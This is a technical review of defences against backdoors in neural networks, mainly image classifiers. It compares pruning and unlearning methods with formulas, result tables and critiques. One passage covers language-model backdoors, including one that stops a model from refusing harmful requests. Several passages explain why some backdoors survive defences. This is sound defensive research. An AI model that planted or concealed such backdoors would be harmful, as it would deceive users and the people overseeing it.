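Hashemifar, Parsa and Zakeri-Nasrabadi (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Datalimited Configuration*, consider a defender who has one clean image per class. Fine-tuning on so little data can overfit and damage the network, so they prune without retraining, using four quantities for each filter.

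The spectral norm $\nu_i$ is the largest singular value of the filter's weights after folding in batch normalisation, as in the method of Zheng and colleagues. It measures how strongly the filter can amplify a pattern in its input, and it needs no data. The gradient saliency $g_i$ is the average size of the clean-loss gradient over the filter's $n_i$ weights, added up over the clean set $D$:

$$g_i=\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\left|\frac{\partial\,\ell(f(x;\theta),y)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|.$$

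The formula takes absolute values before adding, so gradients from different pictures can't cancel each other, but this also discards each gradient's direction.

The activation norm $a_i$ is the average length of the filter's output on clean pictures. The correlation $c_i$ measures how closely the filter's activation follows that of other filters in its layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The suspiciousness score combines all four:

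$$S_i=\nu_i\sqrt{\frac{g_i}{c_i\,a_i}}.$$

A filter scores high if it has strong weights and a large gradient, responds weakly to clean images and behaves independently of its neighbours. The method prunes every filter whose z-score within its layer exceeds a cut-off. Hashemifar and colleagues chose the cut-off using both clean accuracy and attack success rate, but a defender without the trigger could not measure the attack success rate.

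A large gradient raises the score, which is odd. Hashemifar and colleagues treat the gradient as a measure of how strongly the filter influences the network's output, but in Liu and colleagues' older account, backdoored neurons are dormant on clean data and receive almost no gradient. The activation norm in the score follows that older account, so two parts of the formula rest on conflicting assumptions about backdoored filters.

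The experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. The four attacks were BadNets, a blended pattern, a Trojan attack with a square trigger, and a clean-label attack, in which the attacker does not relabel any images. With ten clean images, the method lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.9% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.1%. With the same images, Adversarial Neuron Pruning left an average ASR of 50% and a clean accuracy of 79%.

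Hashemifar and colleagues also pruned with each quantity alone. The averages below come from their results for the four attacks.

| Score used for pruning | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 93.4% | 99.9% |
| Spectral norm | 87.5% | 6.5% |
| Gradient saliency | 73.7% | 49.4% |
| Activation norm | 92.2% | 82.7% |
| Correlation | 68.4% | 23.6% |
| All four combined | 89.1% | 2.4% |

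(The paper prints an average ASR of 48.25% for the activation norm, which does not match its four individual values.)

The spectral norm, which requires no clean data, accounts for most of the drop in ASR. Adding the other three quantities lowers the ASR by a further 4 points and preserves 1.6 points more accuracy. Gradient saliency alone often selects the wrong filters. Against BadNets, it reduced clean accuracy to 75% and left the ASR at 89%. Hashemifar and colleagues did not test the combined score with only the saliency removed, so the gradient's contribution remains unknown.

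### How weight decay ties size to importance

*Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024) starts from the network-compression rule that filters with small weights matter little and can be removed. They justify it by weight decay, which keeps shrinking weights unless the training loss maintains them.

The relation between weights and gradients under weight decay, $W=-G_{\text{train}}/\beta$, makes this argument precise. Taking row $i$ and multiplying both sides by $w_i$ gives

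$$\beta\,\|w_i\|^2=-\,w_i\cdot\frac{\partial L_{\text{train}}}{\partial w_i}.$$

Pruning the filter changes its weights by $-w_i$, so the right-hand side is a first-order estimate of how much the training loss would rise. At exact convergence, a filter's squared size is therefore proportional to its estimated importance for everything in the training set. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the training examples is poisoned, the importance splits into two parts:

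$$\beta\,\|w_i\|^2=(1-\varepsilon)\,s_i^{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon\,s_i^{\text{trigger}}.$$

The defender can estimate only $s_i^{\text{clean}}$. If much of a filter's size comes from the second term, the filter will look too large for its importance on clean data.

Li and colleagues base this equation on the assumption that size and clean importance rise together in clean filters. They do not derive the equation, but they support the assumption with measurements. For each filter in backdoored ResNet-18 models, they set the weights to zero and recorded the change in loss on clean and triggered pictures. Across six attacks, most backdoored filters had larger weights than clean filters whose removal raised the clean loss by the same amount. A defender could not repeat this test because it requires the triggers.

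Removing thousands of filters one at a time is also slow. For practical use, Li and colleagues replace the measured change with the first-order estimate

$$s_i=\left|\,w_i\cdot\frac{\partial L_{\text{clean}}}{\partial w_i}\right|$$

and rescale sizes and saliencies within each layer to make layers comparable. Unlike the gradient saliency of Hashemifar and colleagues, this version multiplies the gradient by the weights. A filter with large weights and a tiny gradient therefore counts as unimportant, and its size makes it suspicious.

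The first-order estimate can be poor in a well-trained network. Suppose the loss depends on one weight as $\tfrac12(w-2)^2$, and training has brought the weight to 1.9. The gradient is −0.1, so the estimated rise in loss from removing the weight is 0.19, but the actual rise would be almost 2. At $w=2$ the estimate is zero, although removing the weight would raise the loss by 2. Li and colleagues ignore the higher-order terms because they expect ReLU to keep them small. But pruning a large filter changes the network's weights substantially, so the error may be largest for the filters under suspicion.

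Batch normalisation causes another difficulty because, during training, it divides a filter's output by its spread over the current batch, so doubling the filter's weights has practically no effect on the loss. The gradient is then at right angles to $w_i$, and the product $w_i\cdot\partial L/\partial w_i$ is zero however important the filter is. The equation above therefore cannot hold exactly for such filters. The size of their weights reflects a balance between weight decay, which shrinks it, and the training updates, which increase it. A defender can get a non-zero saliency by running the network with its stored normalisation statistics, but this does not restore the exact link between size and importance.

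### What Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning does

Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning (MNP) can be used to check a whole model for a backdoor as well as to prune it. Li and colleagues rank all filters by weight size and by saliency, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is weaker in backdoored models than in clean models trained the same way, but a defender has no such clean model for comparison.

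The method's first objective, clean suppression, creates a substitute. It changes the weights $\theta$ to raise the clean loss while shrinking them:

$$\max_\theta\ \big[L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)-\mu\|\theta\|^2\big].$$

This is a form of unlearning, which the next section covers. According to Li and colleagues, a clean model's filters shrink at similar rates and keep their ranking, whereas in a backdoored model the clean weights shrink faster than the backdoored ones and the correlation weakens. They flag a model if the correlation falls to a fifth of its original value or less. Detection rates averaged 98% over six attacks and were lowest, at 92.5%, for an attack that makes a different trigger for each picture. They do not report a separate false-alarm rate for clean models.

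The second objective, the weight penalty, looks for filters to prune. It multiplies each filter by a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$L_{\text{clean}}(m)+\lambda\sum_i m_i\|w_i\|.$$

When all masks equal 1, the derivative of this objective with respect to $m_i$ is $\lambda\|w_i\|+w_i\cdot\partial L_{\text{clean}}/\partial w_i$. If the filter helps on clean data, the second term is negative and equals $-s_i$. The mask therefore starts to fall when the filter is too large for its importance on clean data, so that $\lambda\|w_i\|$ exceeds $s_i$.

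The penalty alone was enough against BadNets and against WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. It could not fully remove more advanced backdoors such as DFST and LIRA, whose filters can have small weights and resemble redundant filters. MNP therefore applies the penalty after clean suppression, when the backdoored filters have large weights relative to the rest.

The third objective, clean preserving, protects filters that the clean task needs. It returns to the original model, lets each mask rise from 1 to 2, and minimises

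$$L_{\text{clean}}(m)-\lambda\sum_i m_i\|w_i\|.$$

Filters whose amplification lowers the clean loss get higher masks. The size term also favours large backdoored filters, so this step works only if $\lambda$ is small. Li and colleagues used 0.0005. MNP adds the masks from the second and third objectives and prunes the filters with the lowest totals. In their experiments, Li and colleagues pruned 30 filters per model, about 0.6% of the neurons in ResNet-18.

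The table shows the main results alongside those of Hashemifar and colleagues. Its averages are calculated from the results for individual attacks, because some of the averages that Li and colleagues report do not match those results.

| | Hashemifar and colleagues | MNP, CIFAR-10 | MNP, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
| Attacks | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Poisoned share of training data | 1% | 10% | 10% |
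| Clean data | 10 images | 500 images | 1% of the training set |
| Clean accuracy, before and after | 93.4%, 89.1% | 92.9%, 92.2% | 89.6%, 88.7% |
| ASR, before and after | 99.9%, 2.4% | 99.4%, 4.0% | 96.7%, 4.5% |

The settings differ too much to rank the two methods. On CIFAR-10, MNP was tested with 50 times as many clean pictures and ten times as much poison, which may have made the backdoored filters easier to find. In the weight-decay equation, a smaller $\varepsilon$ means that the backdoor accounts for less of a filter's size, other things being equal. The results fit this explanation. With 5,000 poisoned pictures, MNP reduced the ASR of BadNets to 0.5% and kept clean accuracy at 92.1%. With 250, the ASR after pruning was 10.4% and clean accuracy was 85.8%. In a version of the attack that moves every class to the next one, 250 poisoned pictures gave an ASR of 63.5%, which MNP lowered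 only to 44.4%. Among the ten main attacks, DFST was the hardest to remove, with an ASR of 20.4% after pruning.

A low ASR also does not prove that a method found the right filters. According to Iwahana and colleagues, the pruning method of Zheng and colleagues uses large weights as a stand-in for high TAC. Neither Hashemifar and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report how many of their pruned filters had a high TAC, so some of those filters may have had little to do with the backdoor.

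### Are large weights important?

In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption behind both compression and MNP. They use "neuron" for a single weight, so their results concern individual connections, not whole filters. They tested backdoor-free LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes.

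The first experiment set one weight at a time to zero, measured the network's accuracy, and ranked the weights by how much accuracy fell. It then compared this ranking with a ranking by absolute size. On CIFAR-10, slightly more than 25% of the weights in the top tenth by size were also in the top tenth by accuracy loss. Unrelated rankings would give about 10%. The association is weak, and the largest 1% to 2% of weights on CIFAR-10 did no better.

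The overlap may understate how closely weight size is related to importance. Setting a single weight to zero barely changes the accuracy of a large network, so much of the ranking by damage is noise. Chen and colleagues consider this ranking most reliable for the small LeNet, where an additional test on charts of futures prices gave an overlap of 42%.

In their second experiment, they changed many weights together and found a stronger effect. Adding the same small constant to the largest tenth of ResNet-18's weights lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth. In a third experiment, they removed groups of weights and retrained the rest. The two ResNets could not recover after losing the largest tenth, and most of this damage came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1%. Large weights therefore matter as a group, even though size is a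 poor guide to which individual weights matter.

The low overlap suggests that a backdoor score could raise false alarms. If most large weights in a clean network have little measurable importance, a score that looks for large but unimportant weights could also flag many harmless ones. Summing hundreds of weights per filter may reduce the noise, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. The concentration of damage adds a second risk, because a method that penalises size without a good estimate of importance could remove the weights that the network cannot replace.

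A test on whole neurons found that the link between weight size and importance depended on network size and regularisation. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, trained small fully connected networks to recognise handwritten digits. They measured each neuron's importance by its Shapley value, the average change in accuracy from adding the neuron to many combinations of the others. Without regularisation, importance had almost no correlation with average weight size in networks of up to 50 hidden neurons, about as many as the task required. The correlation was higher in larger networks. With L1 or L2 regularisation, which penalises the absolute or squared size of the weights, it was high at every network size. The L2 penalty has the same form as the weight decay in MNP.

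Li and colleagues' assumption is therefore plausible for models trained with enough weight decay, but they report that the correlation is less clear in weakly regularised or unfinished models. A defender who downloads a model may not know how it was trained, and an attacker who controls the training can turn weight decay off. Chen and colleagues do not state how much weight decay they used, so the low overlap they found could partly reflect weak regularisation.

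### Filters that serve both tasks

Under the weight decay equation, a filter can have large clean and trigger terms at the same time, as in the hybrid filters of Li and colleagues. They suppose that some of a hybrid filter's weights serve the clean task and others serve the backdoor. MNP's third objective makes the hybrid filters that the clean task needs the last to be pruned, so any part of the backdoor they carry stays in the model.

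Even a researcher who had the trigger could not find the best set of filters to prune by measuring the loss from removing each one separately and adding up the results. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) points out that the effect of pruning several filters is nonlinear. For example, two filters that detect the same edge can replace each other, so removing either one barely changes the loss, but removing both may raise it a lot.

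Early experiments by Liu and colleagues show that pruning works less well when a backdoor shares neurons with the clean task. In their speech recogniser, pruning dormant neurons reduced the attack success rate of an ordinary backdoor to 13%, with a 4% loss of clean accuracy. Against the pruning-aware attack, which uses the active neurons, clean accuracy and attack success fell gradually together, so the defender could no longer remove the backdoor with only a small loss of clean accuracy.

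An attacker may not need to plan for this. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports a clean-label attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate by brief pulses. Pruning the least active neurons until clean accuracy had fallen by 4 points did not consistently reduce the ASR. The paper attributes this to the correct labels, which force the network to learn the trigger with neurons that clean examples already use. Other clean-label backdoors have been less resistant. In the image networks above, Hashemifar and colleagues reduced the ASR of such an attack to 2.3%, and Li and colleagues to 0.6%. Those methods used other scores and a different type of network, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

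Results for language models also depend on the backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several kinds of pruning, including removing weights by size. For a backdoor that stops the model from refusing harmful requests, pruning individual weights across the whole model reduced the ASR to about 2%, but the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to about 0.30, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. A backdoor that changed the model's expressed sentiment was at least as widely distributed as the model's general ability, and it survived or grew stronger as pruning damaged the model.

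In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) treat most filters as a backbone shared by the clean task and the backdoor, and learn two opposite masks for the rest. One mask removes the suspected backdoor, and the other removes filters that only the clean task needs. They use the model with the second mask to generate artificial triggers, because any small change to a picture that still causes the same error in that model probably relies on the backdoor. They then adjust the first mask until these triggers no longer work.

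The team compared this method with others in 288 test cases covering eight attacks, four architectures and three datasets. With two clean pictures per class, it reduced the median ASR to 5.6%, but the models lost a median of 17.3% of their original clean accuracy. Adversarial Neuron Pruning had a median accuracy loss of zero but left a median ASR of 51.4%. With 100 pictures per class, the new method's ASR fell to 4.2% and its accuracy loss to 6.5%, while Adversarial Neuron Pruning had an ASR of 16.7% and no accuracy loss.

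Dunnett and colleagues also measured how often triggered pictures returned to their correct class, which neither clean accuracy nor ASR measures. If the repaired network classifies a triggered picture of a car as a ship, the attack no longer counts as successful, but the classification is still wrong. With 100 pictures per class, the median rate of correct answers on triggered pictures was 21% below the original clean accuracy for their method and 57% below it for Adversarial Neuron Pruning. FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the weights instead of deleting filters, fell only 15.5% short, with a median ASR of 3.3% and no median loss of clean accuracy. With two pictures per class, however, FT-SAM fell 55% short, compared with 39% for their method.

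## Weight changes when clean data are unlearned

Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning raises the loss on clean data so that backdoored filters stand out by their size. A related family of methods also raises this loss, but measures how far each neuron's weights move. Neurons whose weights move most are suspected of being backdoored.

Researchers call this process unlearning, because it runs ordinary training in reverse. Each step adds the gradient to the weights instead of subtracting it:

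$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{clean}}(\theta).$$

After enough steps, the "bird" network no longer recognises cars, dogs or real birds. The defender compares this copy with the original and then discards the copy.

### Neuron weight change

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, unlearn until clean accuracy has fallen to 10%, which is the level of guessing among ten classes. They then give each neuron a score, the neuron weight change (NWC):

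$$\mathrm{NWC}_i=\sum_j\big|W^{\text{ul}}_{ij}-W^{\text{bd}}_{ij}\big|.$$

$W^{\text{bd}}$ denotes a layer's weights in the backdoored model, and $W^{\text{ul}}$ denotes the same weights after unlearning. The score is the sum of the absolute weight changes in one row.

The difference between the two matrices is $\eta\sum_t G_t$, the scaled sum of the clean gradients over the unlearning steps. After a single small step, NWC is therefore close to the static gradient saliency of Hashemifar and colleagues. Over many steps the two differ, because a well-trained network's errors start very small and approach 1 as unlearning proceeds. The late steps can be hundreds of times larger than the early ones and dominate the sum. Using many steps avoids the vanishing gradients of a trained network, but the score then mostly reflects gradients in a network that is already badly damaged.

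All neurons in a fully connected layer receive the same inputs, so their NWC scores can differ only through their errors. Suppose a clean picture produces the inputs $(2,1,0)$, where the third input responds only to the white patch. Three neurons have errors of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the step size is 0.1. Their weights change by $(0.02,0.01,0)$, $(0.06,0.03,0)$ and $(0.12,0.06,0)$, which gives NWC values of 0.03, 0.09 and 0.18. The weight on the patch input doesn't change in any of the three neurons. NWC measures how strongly the clean loss depends on a neuron's output, and a large weight on the patch input doesn't raise the score by itself.

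NWC is also a sum over weights, so filters with more weights tend to score higher. In ResNet-18, a filter in the first layer has 27 weights and one in the last convolutional layer has 4,608, so NWC comparisons are fairest between neurons in the same layer.

### Two observations about backdoored models

To test whether NWC is related to the backdoor, Lin and colleagues unlearned the same models again, using images with the trigger instead of clean ones. This "poison unlearning" stops when the attack success rate (ASR) has fallen to about 10%. Neurons whose weights change a lot during this process presumably contribute to the backdoor. A defender could not run this comparison, because it requires the trigger.

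Lin and colleagues plotted the weight changes from clean and poison unlearning for the last convolutional layer of a PreAct-ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. For all four attacks plotted, the neurons that changed most in clean unlearning also tended to change most in poison unlearning. They describe the correlation as strong but give no coefficient. Two further tests support ranking neurons by their weight change in clean unlearning. This ranking matched the trigger-activated change (TAC) better than four older rankings did, and when it replaced average activation in Fine-Pruning, the attack success rate (ASR) after repair fell for most of the eight attacks tested.

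The second observation concerns what Lin and colleagues call backdoor activeness. During one pass of clean unlearning, they measured the average size of each neuron's gradient in backdoored models and in a clean one. The gradients were consistently larger in the backdoored models. The highest average activation in the last convolutional layer was also larger, at 1.71 compared with 0.57 in the clean model.

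The backdoor may not directly cause the larger gradients. Every gradient has the network's errors as a factor, so a model that is slightly less confident on clean pictures would show larger gradients throughout, whether or not particular neurons responded to a trigger. A defender also has no clean version of the network for comparison. Lin and colleagues use activeness only as a reason to keep gradients small during repair.

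### Zeroing the most-changed weights

Their method, Two-Stage Backdoor Defense (TSBD), first ranks neurons by NWC and selects the top 15%. In the original model, it then sets to zero the 70% of these neurons' weights that changed most. In ResNet-18, this would affect about 720 neurons, whereas Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning removed 30. TSBD therefore relies on later training to repair the damage.

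Zeroing only the most-changed weights reduces clean accuracy less than zeroing whole neurons. Lin and colleagues compared the two methods on four CIFAR-10 models, increasing the number of neurons affected until the attack success rate was practically zero. Clean accuracy was then 70–76% when they zeroed whole neurons and 81–83% when they zeroed only the most-changed weights.

The second stage fine-tunes the network on clean data with a penalty on the size of the gradient:

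$$L_{\text{ft}}(\theta)=L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)\|_2 .$$

Differentiating the penalty exactly would require second derivatives, so TSBD approximates the derivative. It computes the gradient at the current weights, takes a trial step of length 0.05 uphill, and computes the gradient again. It then updates the weights with a mixture of 30% of the first gradient and 70% of the second.

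The main experiments covered eight attacks, with 10% of the training data poisoned and clean data equal to 5% of the training set (2,500 images for CIFAR-10). On PreAct-ResNet18, the average attack success rate fell from 97.3% to 2.2%, while average clean accuracy rose from 91.3% to 91.7%. The accuracy gain came from three models that the attacks had left with unusually low accuracy. The other five lost between 0.6 and 2 points.

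Plain fine-tuning on the same 2,500 images already reduced the ASR of BadNets to 1.5%, so some of these results provide little evidence about NWC. The first stage matters more for the attacks that survive fine-tuning. Against the blended pattern, fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 96.1%, while TSBD left 2.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the corresponding figures were 97.7% and 2.3%, but clean accuracy fell from 56.0% to 53.6%. On CIFAR-10 with a different network, VGG19-BN, TSBD left an average ASR of 5.1%. Adversarial Neuron Pruning left 0.9% but lost more accuracy.

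With less clean data, TSBD mainly loses accuracy. At 0.5% of the training set, or 250 images, the average ASR was still 2.9%, but clean accuracy had dropped to 86.4%. A smaller share of poisoned training data is a bigger problem for TSBD, which worked less well at 1% poisoning than at 5% or 10%. Lin and colleagues suggest that backdoored neurons stand out less during unlearning when the poisoning rate is low. Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning had the same difficulty with BadNets.

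### Does zeroing remove the backdoor?

After the first stage alone, the ASR was 0.00% in all four models for which Lin and colleagues report it, and clean accuracy fell by between 9.8 and 10.8 points in each. These results could mean that the networks stopped predicting the attacker's class altogether, rather than that the backdoor was completely removed. One in ten CIFAR-10 test pictures belongs to that class, so never predicting it would lower accuracy by about ten points and reduce the ASR to exactly zero. Lin and colleagues don't report accuracy for each class, so this remains a conjecture.

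Their tests of different learning rates fit it. The learning rate sets how far each fine-tuning step moves the weights.

| Fine-tuning of the zeroed model | Clean accuracy, blended | ASR, blended | ASR, low-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 92.9% | 29.3% | 37.0% |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 92.9% | 15.2% | 12.0% |
| Learning rate 0.01 (default) | 91.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

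The gentlest fine-tuning restored most of the accuracy but also much of the backdoor, even though the defender's pictures contain no triggers. Part of the backdoor must therefore have survived in the weights that TSBD had not zeroed. This may be because clean pictures hardly activate the trigger feature. According to the gradient formula, the weights on that feature would then hardly change during unlearning, so a rule that zeroes the most-changed weights would leave them in place. The larger steps of the default setting seem to overwrite what remains of the backdoor.

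The gradient penalty also lowered the average ASR over the four models from 5.3% to 2.1% during fine-tuning at the default learning rate. But a learning rate of 0.001, which gives slightly better clean accuracy, leaves more of the backdoor intact, and a defender without the trigger could not see this.

### ULRL and the output layer

Min, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, use the same signal in a single layer. Their method, ULRL ("unlearn and relearn"), updates the whole network to raise the loss on clean data, but scores only the rows of the final layer. Each row is a "neuron" that produces the output for one class. A CIFAR-10 network has ten of them, each with 512 weights and a bias.

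ULRL stops unlearning when accuracy on the defender's pictures falls below 20%, then adds up the absolute weight changes in each row and flags rows whose totals are far from the median. In an example with a blended trigger and class 0 as the target, the rows for classes 0 and 6 had values of 23.20 and 12.43, well above the cut-off of 3.5. Min and colleagues base this cut-off on the median absolute deviation (MAD), but their printed formula does not divide by the layer's MAD, so it is unclear what scale the 3.5 applies to.

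A flagged row points to a class and leaves open which hidden filters recognise the trigger. It can't simply be pruned either. Setting the "bird" row to zero would disable the backdoor but also ruin the network's ability to recognise birds. ULRL instead gives each flagged row new random weights, sets its bias to zero and fine-tunes the whole network to minimise

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\alpha\sum_{i\in S}\frac{w_i\cdot w_i^{\text{old}}}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_i^{\text{old}}\|}.$$

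$S$ is the set of flagged rows. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between a row's new and old weights, so the penalty pushes the new row away from the old direction and, if possible, towards its opposite.

The old "bird" row responded to both real birds and the patch. The new row has to recognise birds while pointing in a different direction. The hidden layers can make this possible by representing birds differently, which may break the link between the patch and the class. In the example, the ASR was 28.1% after three passes through the clean data and 0.5% after eight, with a clean accuracy of 90.4%.

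Min and colleagues report the same starting accuracy and ASR for eight CIFAR-10 models as Lin and colleagues, to two decimal places. Both teams used the same public benchmark and appear to have repaired the same models, which allows a rare direct comparison. The table shows the ASR after repair, with ULRL's averages calculated from its individual results.

| Attack | Before | Fine-tuning only, 5% clean data | TSBD, 5% | TSBD, 1% | ULRL, 1% |
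|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.0% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Blended | 99.9% | 96.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Input-aware (new trigger for each picture) | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 99.3% | 78.4% | 2.6% | 8.4% | 0.2% |
| SIG (wave pattern, correct labels) | 98.3% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| SSBA (hidden pattern, different for each picture) | 97.9% | 74.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
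| Trojan | 100.0% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| WaNet | 89.7% | 17.1% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Average ASR | 97.3% | 34.8% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Average clean accuracy | 91.3% | 92.1% | 91.7% | 89.6% | 90.6% |

With 500 clean images, ULRL removed more of the backdoor than TSBD in seven of the eight models and kept one more point of accuracy. It reset only one or a few rows, which suggests that locating hundreds of hidden filters may be unnecessary if the aim is only to repair the model.

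ULRL did not have this advantage on every network. On VGG19-BN, it left an average ASR of 12.7% across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, with 36.9% for SSBA and 25.7% for WaNet. Min and colleagues report that higher learning rates removed several of the backdoors that remained, but a defender who can't measure the ASR would not know when to raise the rate.

Some of ULRL's reported accuracy gains also come from repairing broken models. On Tiny ImageNet, the average gain was 4.6 points over nine attacks. One attack had left its model with a clean accuracy of 2%, and repairing that model added 54.5 points. The models from the other eight attacks lost 1.7 points on average.

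With only 50 or 100 clean pictures, ULRL often failed to lower the ASR enough against the low-frequency, WaNet, SSBA and input-aware attacks. Min and colleagues conjecture that unlearning on so few pictures does not identify the right rows. Results improved clearly at 250 pictures and were best at 500 to 1,000.

Feature Shift Tuning, an earlier method, is close to a control for ULRL's choice of rows because it resets the entire final layer. In Min and colleagues' tests with 1% clean data, it did about as well as ULRL on clean CIFAR-10 images but left an average ASR of 11.4% over twelve attacks, compared with 1.3% for ULRL. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced clean accuracy by 26.5 points. Resetting only a few rows therefore preserves much more clean accuracy when there are many classes. The two methods also use different penalties, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in ASR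 comes from picking the right rows. Resetting the same number of random rows would isolate that effect.

Rankings between methods need caution because two papers can report very different results for the same method. Both papers report results for Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, an earlier method that unlearns clean data and then learns a pruning mask. For the model with the blended trigger, Lin and colleagues report an ASR of 79.7% and a clean accuracy of 88.8% after repair, while Min and colleagues report an ASR of 0.0% and a clean accuracy of about 70%. The difference must come from the settings, including the amount of clean data, which was 0.5% in one paper and 1% in the other.

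### A different loss and a repair without data

*Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) changes the loss used to compute the score. It uses the loss on triggered pictures with their correct labels, and scores each filter by the average absolute gradient of its weights. A high score means that changing the filter would do a lot to correct the network's answers on triggered pictures. The method prunes the highest-scoring filter, recomputes all the gradients and repeats until clean accuracy falls too far or the loss stops improving. This targets the backdoor more directly than clean unlearning, but the defender must first reconstruct the trigger, and the experiments assume a faithful reconstruction. With 100 pictures per class on CIFAR-10 and PreAct-ResNet18, the ASR was 7.3% for BadNets, 3.3% for the blended pattern and 1.9%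 for the low-frequency attack. It remained at 43.6% for BPP, an attack that slightly reduces an image's colour depth. Adversarial Neuron Pruning reached 0.2% on BPP without being given the trigger, although its clean accuracy was six points lower.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, keep NWC but replace the clean pictures with random noise and random labels. They prune the neurons whose weights change most, which removes most of the backdoor but reduces accuracy. With no data for fine-tuning, they repair the model with optimal transport, a method for moving quantities between two sets of positions over the shortest total distance. In each layer, it matches the neurons of the pruned model with those of the backdoored one by the distance between their weights, and sends more weight to the positions with high NWC. This fills the pruned positions with copies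 of nearby clean neurons. The final network is a weighted average of this model and the backdoored one, which dilutes the backdoor but keeps some of its original weights. For the blended trigger on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 99.9% to 1.6% and clean accuracy from 93.5% to 92.0%. For the input-aware attack, the ASR fell to 0.4% and accuracy dropped by four points.

### Why clean unlearning should move backdoored neurons

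Clean pictures contain no trigger, so it is not obvious why unlearning them should affect the neurons that respond to the trigger. Under Liu and colleagues' account of dormant neurons, these neurons would get no gradient from clean pictures, so their NWC would be zero at first.

To explain this, Lin and colleagues examined activations in the last convolutional layer. The response to triggered images rose during clean unlearning and fell during poison unlearning, while the response to clean images changed little. They conclude that neurons that respond strongly to the trigger are easy to modify, and that raising these responses suppresses the clean function and so lowers clean accuracy.

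The measured changes connect clean unlearning with the trigger, but they don't establish that a stronger trigger response raises the clean loss. The clean loss depends only on how the network responds to clean images, so a stronger response to an absent trigger cannot raise it. The growing trigger response is more likely a side effect of weight changes that raise the clean loss in some other way. Lin and colleagues also assume, without testing it, that NWC is proportional to the combined change in clean and triggered activations. One could test the causal claim by freezing the neurons with the strongest trigger response and checking whether clean unlearning then takes longer.

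Min and colleagues hypothesize that the weights in a row serve clean features, backdoor features or neither, and that the backdoor weights change most during unlearning. Their only direct illustration is the example with classes 0 and 6. The gradient formula makes the general claim doubtful, because a weight on a feature absent from clean pictures receives almost no update. They also report that the flagged rows belong to the target class and to victim classes. However, in an attack that sends every class to class 0, all the other classes are victims, so flagging class 6 is not very informative.

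A second, stronger part of their argument is that unlearning favors wrong answers, and the backdoor has already made one of them more likely than the others. Suppose the network gives a clean car a probability of 0.99 for "car", 0.006 for "bird" (the attacker's target) and 0.0005 for each of the other eight classes. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a step of unlearning raises the score of each wrong class in proportion to its probability, so the score for "bird" rises 12 times as much as that of any other wrong class. The probability of "bird" then rises, and the next step raises its score even more. Iwahana and colleagues found that backdoor training moves the target class's boundary closer to clean data, which suggests why the target might start out more likely than the other wrong classes.

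This mechanism would also explain why Wu and Wang's backdoored networks drifted towards the attacker's class under perturbation. In Min and colleagues' example, test accuracy dropped to 4% after two passes of unlearning, below the 10% expected from guessing, so the network had become systematically wrong. The same process could single out a class in a clean network, since some wrong class will always be slightly favored at the start. Running ULRL on clean networks and counting the flagged rows would show how often this produces a false alarm.

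This mechanism explains weight changes in the final layer better than those in hidden filters. For hidden filters, the most informative result comes from Lin and colleagues' 2025 experiments with noise. With BadNets and the blended trigger, they found that weight changes under random unlearning also correlate with those under poison unlearning. Noise with random labels carries no information about the clean task, so the correlation can't depend on unlearning that task. A simpler explanation is that neurons with strong connections to the output have large errors whatever the network unlearns, and their weights therefore change most in every case. A backdoor needs some neurons of this kind to override the normal answer, but the clean task may need them too, which would fit the large drop in accuracy when TSBD zeroes whole neurons.

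NWC also appears to conflict with Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning, which flags filters that keep their size as the clean loss rises. The two methods are compatible if the weights of backdoored filters change a lot without shrinking. Lin and colleagues measured stronger responses to triggered pictures during clean unlearning, which suggests that this is the case. NWC cannot distinguish a filter that grew from one that shrank by the same amount, because it discards the sign of every change.

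## Projection onto the directions of clean updates

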